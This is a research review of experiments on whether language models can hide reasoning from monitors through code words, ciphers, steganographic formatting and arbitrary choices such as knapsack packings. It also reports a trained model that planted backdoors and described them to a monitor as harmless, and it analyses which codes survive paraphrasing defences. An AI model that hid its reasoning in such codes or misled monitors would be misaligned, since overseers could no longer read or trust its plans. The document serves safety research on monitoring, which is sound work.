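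The model had trouble discovering a code during training, though. Even with the final settings, which the researchers had chosen to help it find one, only one coin run in three learned to solve the task without triggering the penalty. Others could get stuck on traces such as "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", even though changing one H to almost any other letter would have raised the reward. When the prompt suggested writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, the model learned quickly and consistently. Adding coded solutions to the training data also sped up learning. This suggests that the main difficulty was discovering a simple code, since the model had little trouble using one. Developers of frontier models train on far more attempts, which would make a chance discovery more likely. A few quick runs with a 7-billion-parameter model showed no notable difference.

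Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning in these experiments stayed legible, because the models avoided the flagged words but did not hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text. The objection is strongest for multiplication, where "times" means the same as the asterisk and only a text search would miss it. It is weaker for R and L, which have no obvious connection with heads and tails, although a reader who had the question would have only two meanings to consider. Even S and D may not be arbitrary. A commenter on the post suggested that they stood for "same" and "different", and that the same model might have noticed this if the researchers had used it as the monitor.

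The MATS researchers drew a similar lesson from the synonyms and misspellings. A model trained against a weak monitor may first use substitutes that depend on the original meaning, and only later, if at all, develop a code unrelated to it. They never trained a model against a language-model monitor, which would recognize "times" and probably "tumpsus", so they could not observe what the model would do next.

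### Codes that a model receives by instruction

An instruction removes the search. In one of their conditions, Schulz and colleagues gave models a code of five words, "disclaim", "overshadow", "marinade", "vantage" and "illusion", for the numbers 0 to 4. A ball that moves from cup 1 to cup 2 and then to cup 3 becomes "overshadow marinade vantage". The model wrote only these words and then its answer, with no attempt to look innocent. (Hiding a computation inside an ordinary-looking answer is much harder, and is the subject of the next section.)

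With prompting alone, only one of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tracked the ball in the ten-move shell game better when it used the code than when it answered immediately, and it needed a few worked examples to do so.

Training made a large difference. In supervised fine-tuning, every model tested learned to write the right code words within 200 training steps. In reinforcement learning on a five-step version of the switch problem, a Qwen model learned to do so almost immediately. When the same model could design its own code for a ten-step version, a fresh copy given the description of the code recovered 98 percent of the states within 100 training steps. Correct code words don't show that the model used them, and many current models can nearly solve short switch problems without writing anything. The GPT-5.5 result is better evidence of use because it compares the same model with and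 without the code.

These results are compatible with the coin experiments because the two set-ups test different things. Schulz and colleagues told the model to use a code and rewarded it for each correct state, which tests whether a model can learn to reason in a code. The coin model received only a penalty for certain strings and a reward for the final answer, which tests whether a penalty will lead a model to reason in a code.

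A five-word code is enough to track a ball under a cup, but planning to sabotage software would need a much richer language. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo and colleagues (2025) prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. The models could reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as rot13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. Their accuracy could fall far in less familiar ciphers, even when they could accurately translate them into English.

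In terms of the loop, those models could do $D$ by itself but struggled to do it while also advancing a calculation and encoding the result. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for ciphers that were more common in pretraining data. Rot13 is common there because internet users have long used it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Further fine-tuning on ciphered reasoning helped, but slowly.

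This is partly reassuring, because models reason best in the ciphers that a monitor is most likely to recognize, and a monitor that can translate the cipher can read the reasoning. Models reason worse in the private codes that would cause more trouble. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and mathematics is only a proxy for the kind of planning that a monitor looks for.

*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* is a smaller project, done as a one-week assignment on the ARENA training course. It tested reasoning under looser restrictions, such as writing in rhyme, in short words, from a small vocabulary or in numbers only. The researchers deleted any text that broke the rule, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still did better than with no written reasoning in nearly every case. The exception was numbers-only reasoning on questions that require several linked facts.

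They also had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reason in emojis on school mathematics problems. It did better than with no reasoning, and blocking all non-emoji tokens during the reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers doubt that the emojis were a working code, because few transcripts used them to express the problem (five apple emojis for five apples, for example). They suspect instead that nearly any string of tokens gives the model room for extra internal computation.

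When they switched to reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for using emojis whenever its answer was correct. They hoped it would translate the problem into emojis, but it produced long repetitions of the emojis from the example in the prompt. The reward required only a correct answer and some emojis, so it was the same whether the emojis encoded anything or were just decoration.

### Drift without a penalty

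Codes might also develop when nobody penalizes or requests particular wording. Levy and colleagues point out that if training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning tokens only have to help produce that answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero roughly this way, and the resulting traces were hard to understand. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* notes that for the later R1, DeepSeek used further training to make the text more readable and stop the model from mixing languages.

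Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models and found that most, like R1-Zero, wrote partly illegible traces and then returned to perfectly readable final answers. Claude models were the exception. Legibility got worse on harder questions, which is worrying for monitoring because a model is most likely to need its trace on hard tasks.

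It is less clear whether the illegible parts contribute to the answer. Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its trace, and accuracy fell by 53 percent. The model evidently lost something it had been using, but besides removing a possible code, the deletion left gaps in the argument and made the model continue from a text it would never have written. The deleted passages may also have included ordinary steps in a compressed form that an informed reader could have reconstructed. If the model used those positions only for extra internal computation, deleting them would lower accuracy even though the words meant nothing.

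However, when Jose sampled several traces for the same question, legibility did not correlate with whether the answer was right. This is evidence against the idea that illegible text gives the model a large advantage, but it doesn't rule out a code, because a model could do the same work legibly in one attempt and illegibly in the next. Jose's possible explanations for the illegible text include steganography, artefacts of training, and "vestigial" tokens, which training may have reinforced merely because they appeared in successful attempts. A better test would be to change a value inside an illegible passage and see whether later steps followed the change, as in the coin and shell-game experiments. However, the experimenter would first have to know which part of the passage held a value.

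Pressure to be brief can push a trace in the same direction. Developers save money when a model solves a problem in fewer tokens, and the ARENA researchers imitated this pressure by rewarding a Qwen model for shorter reasoning. The model began to shorten people's names to single letters, using another letter or symbol when two names started with the same letter. It also did this on a different set of questions. The researchers don't count this as encoded reasoning, since anyone who reads the trace can see which letter stands for which person. It could become a problem if the abbreviations accumulated, but the experiment didn't show that.

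How a code arises affects how easily a monitor can detect it. A penalty selects for text that the monitor passes, so any code it produces will be hard for that monitor to detect. Drift involves no such selection, so a code that arises this way may be impossible to read but often looks strange, and a monitor can flag strange text without understanding it. If a developer then penalized the strange passages, the penalty would select for text that the monitor misses.

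Strange wording in a model's reasoning is hard to interpret by itself. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues reported that certain odd words kept recurring in traces from OpenAI's o3, and those words inspired the five code words in the shell game. GPT-5.5's results with that code show that a model can use such words to keep track of a computation, but they don't show whether o3 was doing so or had only picked up a verbal habit.

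## Reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text

Steganographic reasoning is harder to notice than strange words in a trace, because the text that carries the computation also reads as a sensible answer to some other question. This would defeat Schulz's safety argument, because a monitor could read an entire trace that the model needed for its reasoning and find nothing wrong.

Nobody has observed a production model hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text, according to Schulz and colleagues. They see three possible reasons. Current training may put too little direct pressure on reasoning traces, models may have too little control over what they write in them, or the skill may be hard to learn. Their experiments test the last possibility by trying to teach models the skill.

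### Hiding a value the model already knows

Some models can already write steganographic messages. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) gave 34 models a sequence of numbers, a table pairing each digit with a letter, and an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The model had to answer the question in sentences whose first letters encoded the digits. With four digits to hide, Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 92 percent of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54 percent of the time. When every number was a single digit, it encoded all the eight-digit sequences correctly. Accuracy fell as the sequences grew, from 79 percent of the numbers at eight digits to 12 percent at fifty.

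A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the question and answer without knowing about the code, flagged only about 1 percent of Opus 4.5's single-digit attempts. Average accuracy rose across the Claude Opus line, from 43 percent for Opus 4 to 55 percent for Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1 and refused more often.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) studied collusion between language models, and Schulz and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that messaging can also emerge from training, specifically reinforcement learning against a monitor. According to Karpov, when models were prompted to hide messages, the messages held up to about 4.6 bits, enough to pick out one of 24 alternatives. OpenAI's o1 mostly colluded through legible hints in its tone rather than a true code.

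A model could use a hidden message of a few bits to signal to another model which of several options to choose. The message would contain only the conclusion, which the first model must have reached somewhere else.

### Why the combination may be harder

Models can send hidden messages, and with some training they can reason in code words. It would be natural to expect them to manage both together. The loop from the previous section helps to show why they might not. Let $u$ be the text written so far, $m_k$ a value supplied in the prompt, and $x_k$ the next piece of the hidden problem. The three behaviours then require the model to produce

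$$\text{messaging: } E(m_k,\, u)$$
$$\text{encoded reasoning: } E\big(f(D(c_{k-1}),\, x_k)\big)$$
$$\text{steganographic reasoning: } E\big(f(D(u),\, x_k),\, u\big).$$

In the first and last lines, $E$ has to choose words that both carry the value and continue the visible text. The table lists the work this involves.

| Job | Messaging | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
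| Decode the previous value | no | yes | yes |
| Compute the next value | no | yes | yes |
| Encode it | yes | yes | yes |
| Write sensible text about something else | yes | no | yes |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model must do all four tasks in a single forward pass. Models can manage smaller combinations, but doing all four together may require internal mechanisms that none of the easier tasks would produce. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not design their experiments to test it. Karpov similarly assumes that steganographic reasoning requires a model to use two skills in one pass.

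The hypothesis that a single pass lacks room to decode, compute and encode fits codes that put a value in every word better than codes that put one in every sentence. With a sentence-level code, the model might write twenty tokens between values. In principle, it could decode and compute during those passes, leaving only the encoding for the start of the next sentence. But prompted models failed with sentence-level codes too. Either they had not learned to spread the work across passes, or the lack of room in a single pass is only part of the difficulty.

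### Comparing the three behaviours

Schulz and colleagues switched off each model's chain of thought and looked for the hidden computation in its visible answer, so poor control over the chain of thought could not explain a failure. Each prompt for steganographic reasoning combined an ordinary request, a hidden step-by-step problem, and a rule for recording the problem's intermediate values in the answer, usually in its formatting. In the messaging task, the prompt gave the model the values to record. The prompts for encoded reasoning included no ordinary request, and the model wrote only code words.

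The hidden problems were the switch problem, the shell game and the running total of remainders after division by 3. After writing the text, the model gave its answer to the hidden problem on a separate line, and the researchers removed that line before the monitor saw the text.

The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 on whether anything in it seemed to be there for an unrelated reason. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as covert. Between 94 and 99 percent of ordinary answers from their datasets scored 3 or less, compared with at most 4 percent of answers with obvious insertions, except for one milder kind of insertion, where 15 percent did. The monitor did not know the codes, so "covert" here means that the text looks normal to a reader who does not know what to look for. Given a description of a code, the monitor could have decoded the formatting.

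In the first experiments, eight models received a description of the code and worked examples. Several could send messages both accurately and covertly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, encoded 87 percent of the values correctly with one code, and its messages had an average suspicion rating of 1.2. When the models had to compute the values themselves, almost none were both accurate and covert. They typically got the first few values right and then did no better than chance.

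The researchers think the models worked out those first values in their activations and then wrote them into the text, which is only messaging. In the shell game, no model did better with a covert code than when it answered immediately. More worked examples did not help GPT-5.5 use a covert code, although they had helped it reason in undisguised code words.

Next, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on a five-step switch problem. If $a$ is the share of values encoded correctly, $s$ the monitor's rating, and $g$ is 1 for a properly formatted answer and 0 otherwise, the reward was

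$$R = 0.1\,g + a\,(1.1 - 0.1\,s).$$

A perfect encoding that the monitor rated 10 would receive a reward of only 0.2, while a natural-looking answer with random values would receive 0.6 on average. The model could therefore get a fairly high reward by learning to write innocent-looking text, even before it could do the hidden computation.

The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred steps, reaching nearly perfect accuracy in both. Its progress on steganographic reasoning stalled, and at the last evaluation, after 760 steps, it encoded 69 percent of the values correctly. By then, the average suspicion rating had fallen from 6.2 to the minimum of 1.

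That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing gets half the values right. A model that knew the first two positions of the switch and guessed the other three would average 70 percent. The trained model performed roughly like this. Its first value was always right, and from the third onwards its accuracy was close to chance. The penalty for looking suspicious does not explain the difference from messaging, which had the same penalty.

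The assigned code might have been bad, so the researchers also let the model design its own for a ten-step problem. Messaging reached 99 percent within 140 steps, while steganographic reasoning stayed between 54 and 59 percent.

### What it costs to teach the skill by example

In *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, models trained with reinforcement learning had difficulty finding even simple codes. Supervised fine-tuning spares the model this search by training it on answers in which the hidden computation is already correct. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, and counted the training steps each needed to encode 95 percent of the values correctly. For models that never reached 95 percent, the table gives the length of the run and the final accuracy.

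| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not by 19,000 (50%) |
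| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

Random guessing would score 33 percent on the running total and 20 percent in the shell game. Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps in every case. Models that learned steganographic reasoning needed between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps for it as for messaging. Lightning-30B's failure to learn it is stronger evidence than Inkling's, because Lightning-30B had about ten times its messaging budget, while Inkling, the largest model, had only twice its own.

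A developer who tested the Qwen model at step 9,000 could easily have concluded that it would never learn the task. The model did not get a single complete nine-value running total right until step 4,300, and its accuracy was still below 10 percent around step 9,500, but it passed 90 percent within roughly 900 more steps.

### A cover made of arbitrary choices

The exception in these experiments was a cover task based on the knapsack problem. The model has to choose items of different weights and values to get a high total value while keeping the total weight under a limit. In this version, it tries a series of random packings and reports the best one. Because the packings are supposed to be random, the model can record the position of the switch through its choice of the first item in each packing without making its answer look any worse.

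Schulz and colleagues think this is easy because the choices that carry the code require no work on the visible task. At those points the model only has to decode, compute and encode, as in encoded reasoning.

GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to succeed with prompting alone. Over 24 steps, it encoded every position of the switch correctly, and its final answer was right 92 percent of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 46 percent of the time, no better than chance. This difference is strong evidence that the model was using the hidden values.

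Reinforcement learning also worked. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stalled with the formatting code learned a nine-step knapsack version in about twenty training steps, and its average suspicion rating fell from 3.3 to 1.2. That run rewarded each hidden value separately, which no ordinary training process would do. The researchers therefore repeated the run, rewarding only the final answer to the hidden problem while still reducing the reward for suspicious text.

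The same model stayed near chance for all 40 steps. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100 percent accuracy by step 30, and its hidden values became just as accurate even though training didn't reward their accuracy. When the researchers altered a hidden value in the two successful knapsack runs, 84 percent of the later values in one run and 71 percent in the other reflected the error, so both models were mostly computing through the cover text.

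The larger model succeeded with a code that its prompt described, so it learned that the code was useful but did not invent it. It also did not hide the code very well. Its suspicion rating averaged 5.2 and was still falling when training ended, but even then it was around 4, above the researchers' threshold for covert text.

A list of random packings is an unusually convenient place to hide a computation, because the model makes dozens of similar choices and doesn't have to justify any of them. AI agents also make such choices in ordinary work, for example when they name variables in a program. Schulz and colleagues think monitors should pay particular attention to these choices, but did not test whether a model could use them to compute. They come at less regular intervals than the choices in a list of packings, and are often constrained by what the program does.

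Most features of these experiments should make steganographic reasoning easier to learn than it would be in practice. The researchers asked for the behaviour explicitly, supplied correct examples or frequent rewards, and had the model covertly solve problems much simpler than planning to escape a developer's control. They describe their results as an estimate of how much a model can learn, and make no claim about how likely the behaviour is to arise on its own.

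That estimate could be too low for two reasons. First, some other code might be as easy to learn as the knapsack one and fit any text, though the researchers think this unlikely, partly because the models that designed their own codes did not find one. The second reason, which seems more serious, is that the researchers applied reinforcement learning only to small and midsized models and tested frontier models only with prompts. When just one model in an experiment succeeded, it was a more capable one (GPT-5.5 among the prompted models, and the larger Qwen model when only the final answer earned a reward). The researchers would like safety teams at frontier developers to run the same training on their own models.

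### An earlier positive result

These findings also cast doubt on an apparent early case of steganographic reasoning. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to track a changing orientation while hiding its reasoning in text about something else. According to Schulz and colleagues, the model was right 75.6 percent of the time when told to use the first letters of sentences and 75.5 percent when told to use word counts, compared with 72.1 percent without a code.

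OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions for each code explained the hidden problem more fully than the comparison prompt did. Adding that explanation to the comparison prompt, with no mention of a code, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. Against this fairer comparison, the word-count code did not help any of the models.

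The first-letter code still helped two models, GPT-5-nano by 3.7 points and Qwen3-235B by 5.3 points in a larger follow-up. But the letters did not contain the reasoning. Decoding them gave the right orientations no more often than chance, and answers with better-encoded letters were no more likely to be correct.

Extra room to compute did not explain the gain either. On the longest sequences, Qwen3-235B scored 58.3 percent with the first-letter instruction and 49.9 percent with the fairer comparison prompt. It scored 48.6 percent when it first wrote an ordinary answer to the visible question, with no code. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that trying to encode something in every sentence makes the model go through the problem one move at a time, even though the code itself never works. If they are right, the instruction to use a code helped the model with internalized computation.

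Karpov found no reliable benefit from hidden reasoning on harder problems, which included arithmetic, equations and mazes. He tested five models on problems they could solve with plain reasoning but not when they answered immediately. He compared their hidden reasoning with writing 400 full stops before the answer. These filler tokens mean nothing, but they give the model more positions at which to compute.

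A hidden solution counted as a success only if the monitor missed it, its answer was right, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote the full stops. No combination of model and problem type had a success rate above 11 percent, and most had a rate of zero. All five models had passed a screening test in which they hid a known sequence with the same kind of code, so they could use the code but struggled when they also had to compute.

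Karpov also counted the problems that only one of the two methods solved. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with the full stops and none only with covert reasoning. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 18 and 9, and for GPT-5.4-mini 14 and 11. In a second run with a simpler prompt on two of the problem types, the counts for Opus 4.6 were only 5 and 1, so the direction of the result is more dependable than its size. Some models also refused to hide their reasoning or ignored the instruction, which makes it hard to tell inability from unwillingness. Because the experiments used only prompts, they provide little evidence about what training could produce.

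### Training a model against two monitors

Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) describes a more realistic test. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming-contest problems and plant a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in each solution. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model better at doing this without triggering a monitor. Both tasks involved thinking about code, so harmful reasoning could have blended in without code words or special formatting, which is a looser standard than steganographic reasoning.

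The researchers trained three versions of the model. The first was checked by a monitor that received only the finished program, without its comments. This version planned its backdoors openly in its reasoning and generally succeeded more often when it could reason for longer. The second was checked by a monitor that received both the reasoning and the program. It learned to describe its backdoors, which were not subtle, as harmless parts of the solution in its reasoning, and the monitor often accepted these descriptions.

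The third version faced both monitors and failed if either one flagged it. Longer reasoning did not improve the backdoors in this version. The model could no longer rely on persuasion, because one of the monitors never saw its explanations. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.7 may be unable to reason in a way that is both useful for the backdoor and inconspicuous. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had also fine-tuned the model on examples of its own reasoning that Sonnet 3.7 had reworded to look innocent. Leaving out that step made no significant difference.

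They also rewarded a small Qwen model for solving math problems correctly with reasoning that a classifier judged hard to read. The model learned to fool a weak classifier, in one run by writing a lot of unreadable text before a readable solution. It never learned to reason illegibly when trained against a stronger classifier, even with ten times as much training as it had needed to fool the weak one.

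One possible explanation is that training can't reach a disguise gradually. Disguising part of the reasoning increases reward only if it lowers the chance of a flag by enough to make up for any lost accuracy. If a partial disguise makes the answer worse and the monitor is just as likely to notice, it earns less reward than plain reasoning, and training would have to find an almost complete disguise by chance.

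Anthropic warns against applying these results to the training of commercial models, which uses several orders of magnitude more computation, and it does not recommend training against reasoning monitors. One reason for caution is that the Qwen model fine-tuned by Schulz and colleagues made almost no visible progress for 9,500 steps before it learned steganographic reasoning.

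## What paraphrasing the trace removes

A developer can try to break a code without first finding it. In the paraphrasing defence, a second model, the paraphraser, rewords the trace before the first model reads it again:

1. The first model writes a passage of its trace, such as a paragraph, and pauses.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the passage in other words, with instructions to keep the meaning.
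3. The software deletes the original passage and puts the reworded one in its place.
4. The first model continues from the reworded text, and the cycle repeats until it answers.

If $P$ stands for the rewording and each passage holds one step, the loop for reasoning in a code becomes

$$c_k = E\big(f(D(P(c_{k-1})),\, x_k)\big).$$

The model can continue correctly only if the reworded text decodes to the same state as the original. In the switch problem, the sixth line of the encoded trace has no full stop because the switch is off. A paraphraser that tidies the punctuation would add one, and the model would continue as if the switch were on. With nine of the 13 flips still to come, it would finish with "off" when the right answer is "on". Paraphrasing the plain trace would not cause this error, because a reworded "flip, so off" still means the switch is off.

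The model can read its own exact text until the paraphraser rewrites it, so a code can work within a passage and fails only across passages. Paraphrasing shorter passages leaves less room for this but interrupts the model more often.

At deployment, developers can reword the trace on every task, as described above, to stop a code from working. During training, the model can learn to reason while the paraphraser interrupts it, or it can learn from traces already reworded. In a one-off test, an experimenter can reword some traces and measure whether the model gets fewer answers right, which would suggest that it was using the exact wording.

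### A code made of opening sentences

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) proposed paraphrasing as a defence and measured how much hidden information it removes. Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a model could benefit from a code. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions and a short biography of the user, and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography revealed the user's politics only indirectly. For example, a user might have been born in 1950 and disliked the president elected when they were 22. The model had to work out the election year, recall who won, and combine that with the user's opinion of the winner.

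After training on 2,000 examples of immediate answers, the model matched the user's politics only 54 percent of the time. Roger and Greenblatt then trained it to begin with one of 18 bland introductions, each standing for one election year. For 1972 it wrote "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." With this code, it matched the user's politics an average of 80 percent of the time across six training runs, although in two of them it never learned to use the code accurately.

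As a control, a model trained to start with a random introduction from the same list did no better than with immediate answers. The extra words alone therefore didn't help, which supports the interpretation that the improvement came from the code.

A choice among 18 introductions can carry $\log_2 18$, or about 4.2 bits. The model needed only one bit, to encode whether that year's winner was liberal or conservative. A paraphraser may therefore have to remove nearly all the hidden information to block a short piece of hidden reasoning.

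### How much survives a noisy rewording

Suppose a trace contains 50 formatting choices with two options each, such as a numbered or a bulleted list. A model that controls all of them can store 50 bits. If the paraphraser flips each choice independently with probability $p$, the most that can get through on average is

$$C = 50\,\big(1 - H(p)\big), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Chance of flipping each choice | Bits that survive |
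|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 9.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 27 |
| 1 | 50 |

At $p = 0.1$, about 45 of the 50 choices are still right, but only 27 bits survive because nothing marks which five are wrong. There are about two million ways to pick five choices out of 50, so the code has to use much of its capacity to correct errors.

At the bottom of the table, a paraphraser that flips every choice changes the text as much as possible but removes no information, because the model can interpret each choice as its opposite. To erase the information, the paraphraser has to make its output independent of the original choice, either by picking at random or by always using the same option. Always using bullets, for example, would remove all 50 bits even though it leaves half the choices unchanged.

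Repetition is the simplest way for a code to survive noise. If the model records one bit in three choices and paraphrasing flips each choice 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. At a flipping rate of 45 percent, the majority of even 49 copies would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Repetition also makes decoding harder, because the network has to find the copies and compute the majority in the same layers that do the reasoning. The capacity formula ignores this added difficulty and assumes the best possible code, so a real model would probably transmit less information than the formula gives.

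### How much survived in practice

Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing on six coding schemes built from prompts, programs and watermarking methods that shift a model's word choices. They did not test it on the model they had trained to use introductions. They reasoned that if a paraphraser could defeat schemes stronger than any a model was likely to learn, it should also defeat the model's own codes. In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the coded answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them. The paraphraser should be weak because one that can read the code might also preserve it.

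In one scheme, the model began by giving its age as a chatbot, with 64 possible ages. A paraphraser told to keep all the information would keep the age. Roger and Greenblatt therefore also tested a "context-aware" paraphraser, which saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it.

Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that most damaged the quality of the answers got more than 1 bit through. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a model would need about 8 kilobytes, well over a thousand words, to record the 24 positions of the switch. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that so low a limit would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for long chains of steps, but one bit would have been enough for the political questions, and current reasoning models can produce traces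 many kilobytes long.

A low average can also include occasional large leaks. In one scheme, the model hid a 30-bit message as an invented name or acronym. A version that avoided looking suspicious got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser. If an $n$-bit message arrives intact in a fraction $f$ of answers and is scrambled in the rest, the capacity is close to $fn - H(f)$. By this formula, the whole 30-bit message arrived in about 8 percent of answers.

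In one example story, the model placed a girl in a town called NNOLMH, and the paraphraser reworded the story but kept the town's name. It also copied the made-up password 6JUSHQ, because rewording a password makes it useless. A strange name could be essential to a sentence's meaning, and a weak paraphraser can't always tell whether it is.

Roger and Greenblatt also give a rough formula for such cases. If the receiving model and the paraphraser each independently detect an $n$-bit message with probability $q$, about $nq(1-q)$ bits get through. With 30 bits and $q = 0.9$, that is 2.7 bits, even though the paraphraser detects 90% of messages. They suggest penalizing answers that look suspicious or hard to paraphrase, which would rule out the most blatant acronyms.

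### Codes carried by the meaning

A perfect paraphraser preserves the meaning of a text, including any code that is part of that meaning. A model can list five examples in 120 different orders, which is enough to carry 6.9 bits, and rewording each example doesn't change their order. The choice of examples can also carry information, and a paraphraser weaker than the model may be unable to find equally good replacements.

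Programs can also hide information that is hard to paraphrase away. If two function calls work in either order, their order can encode one bit, but the paraphraser needs to understand the program to know whether swapping them is safe. Roger and Greenblatt give the extreme case of a large prime number chosen for a cryptographic program. A paraphraser might suspect that the number hides information but be unable to generate another large prime to replace it.

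Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording affects six codes in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained a Qwen model to write summaries of loan applications that hid in code whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality determined the "correct" decision, while the financial details indicated it only about 70 percent of the time. All six codes worked perfectly before rewording.

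Two of the codes used formatting, two used wording, and two used meaning. In the "sceptical memo" code, summaries for Welsh applicants contained invented risk categories and complaints about missing information. In the "reinterpretation" code, the same education and job counted for English applicants and against Welsh ones. The table gives the share of correct decisions after paraphrasing by a mild paraphraser, based on an earlier Anthropic prompt, and by an aggressive one instructed to disrupt every possible code.

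| Code | Mild rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reinterpretation | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully disrupted only the active-or-passive code. It left capitalized headings intact, so an instruction to rephrase a text can miss even a very simple code. The aggressive paraphraser was much better at disrupting codes in formatting and wording, but it hardly affected codes in the meaning.

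The 38 percent for "employment" and "job" is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the paraphraser often swapped the two words, as in the lower half of the capacity table. A model that learned to reverse the meanings of the two words would be right 62 percent of the time.

A monitor can at least read a code carried by the text's meaning. In a related loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model learned to signal nationality through a positive or negative tone. The base model, without this training, could extract as much information from the summaries as the trained model. The order of five examples would be much harder for a monitor to interpret, because the text contains no explanation of what the order stands for. Anwar and colleagues also cite work by Mathew and co-authors on collusion between agents as evidence that some hidden messages resist paraphrasing.

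A paraphraser can also translate a code instead of erasing it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword coin-tracking traces in which "Sun" or "East" meant heads and "Moon" or "West" meant tails. They rewarded it when the reworded trace helped a model without the code as much as it helped the original model, which used the code, and penalized it when the rewording changed the original model's answer. This nearly closed the gap in how much the trace helped the two models. The result is promising because a monitor would receive readable text, but the training relied on a model without the code for comparison, and a developer who suspects an unknown code in a frontier model may not have one.

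### What rewording costs

The more a paraphraser changes a text's wording, the more likely it is to change its meaning. In the loan experiments, another model judged that the mild paraphraser had preserved the content of 95 to 100 percent of summaries, depending on the code. The aggressive paraphraser degraded 16 percent of summaries overall. For example, it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, a twelvefold error, and "12 years" into "a decade and a half".

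These mistakes also affected decisions on ordinary summaries, which had no hidden code to remove. Aggressive rewording lowered overall accuracy by only 3 points, but it made the model more willing to accept loans because the vaguer wording left out some of the bad news. An experimenter who saw only the drop in accuracy might have mistaken it for evidence of a hidden code.

Roger and Greenblatt found that the loss of quality from paraphrasing depended on the task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased GPT-4's answers to mathematics questions, the paraphrases kept almost all of the quality advantage those answers had over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own, so it was doing more than solving the problems again. On a varied set of everyday requests, paraphrasing reduced the quality score by 8 percent. They expect larger losses on tasks that depend on exact wording, such as writing poetry or editing a text for clarity.

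Paraphrasing also adds delay, because the main model can't continue until the paraphraser has finished. Rewording GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo would have added about 50 percent to the waiting time, but only about 5 percent to the bill at October 2023 prices.

Interrupting a model's reasoning to paraphrase it may also lower its accuracy. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, asked an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, as paraphrasing at deployment would require. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell by 7 percent, even though no text was paraphrased. A commenter on the post suggested training the model with constant paraphrasing so that it would adapt to the interruptions. This might prevent the loss of accuracy and make codes hidden in formatting useless during training. But it would reward any code that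 survived paraphrasing, so it could also push the model towards codes carried by the meaning of the text.

### Rewording as a test for hidden codes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used paraphrasing as a test a few months before Roger and Greenblatt proposed it as a defence. Lanham and colleagues took traces from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had another model reword the opening sentences. The first model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. The paraphraser was not given the question, so it was less likely to add help with the answer. They reworded only the opening because the last sentences usually state the answer, which the model would then repeat.

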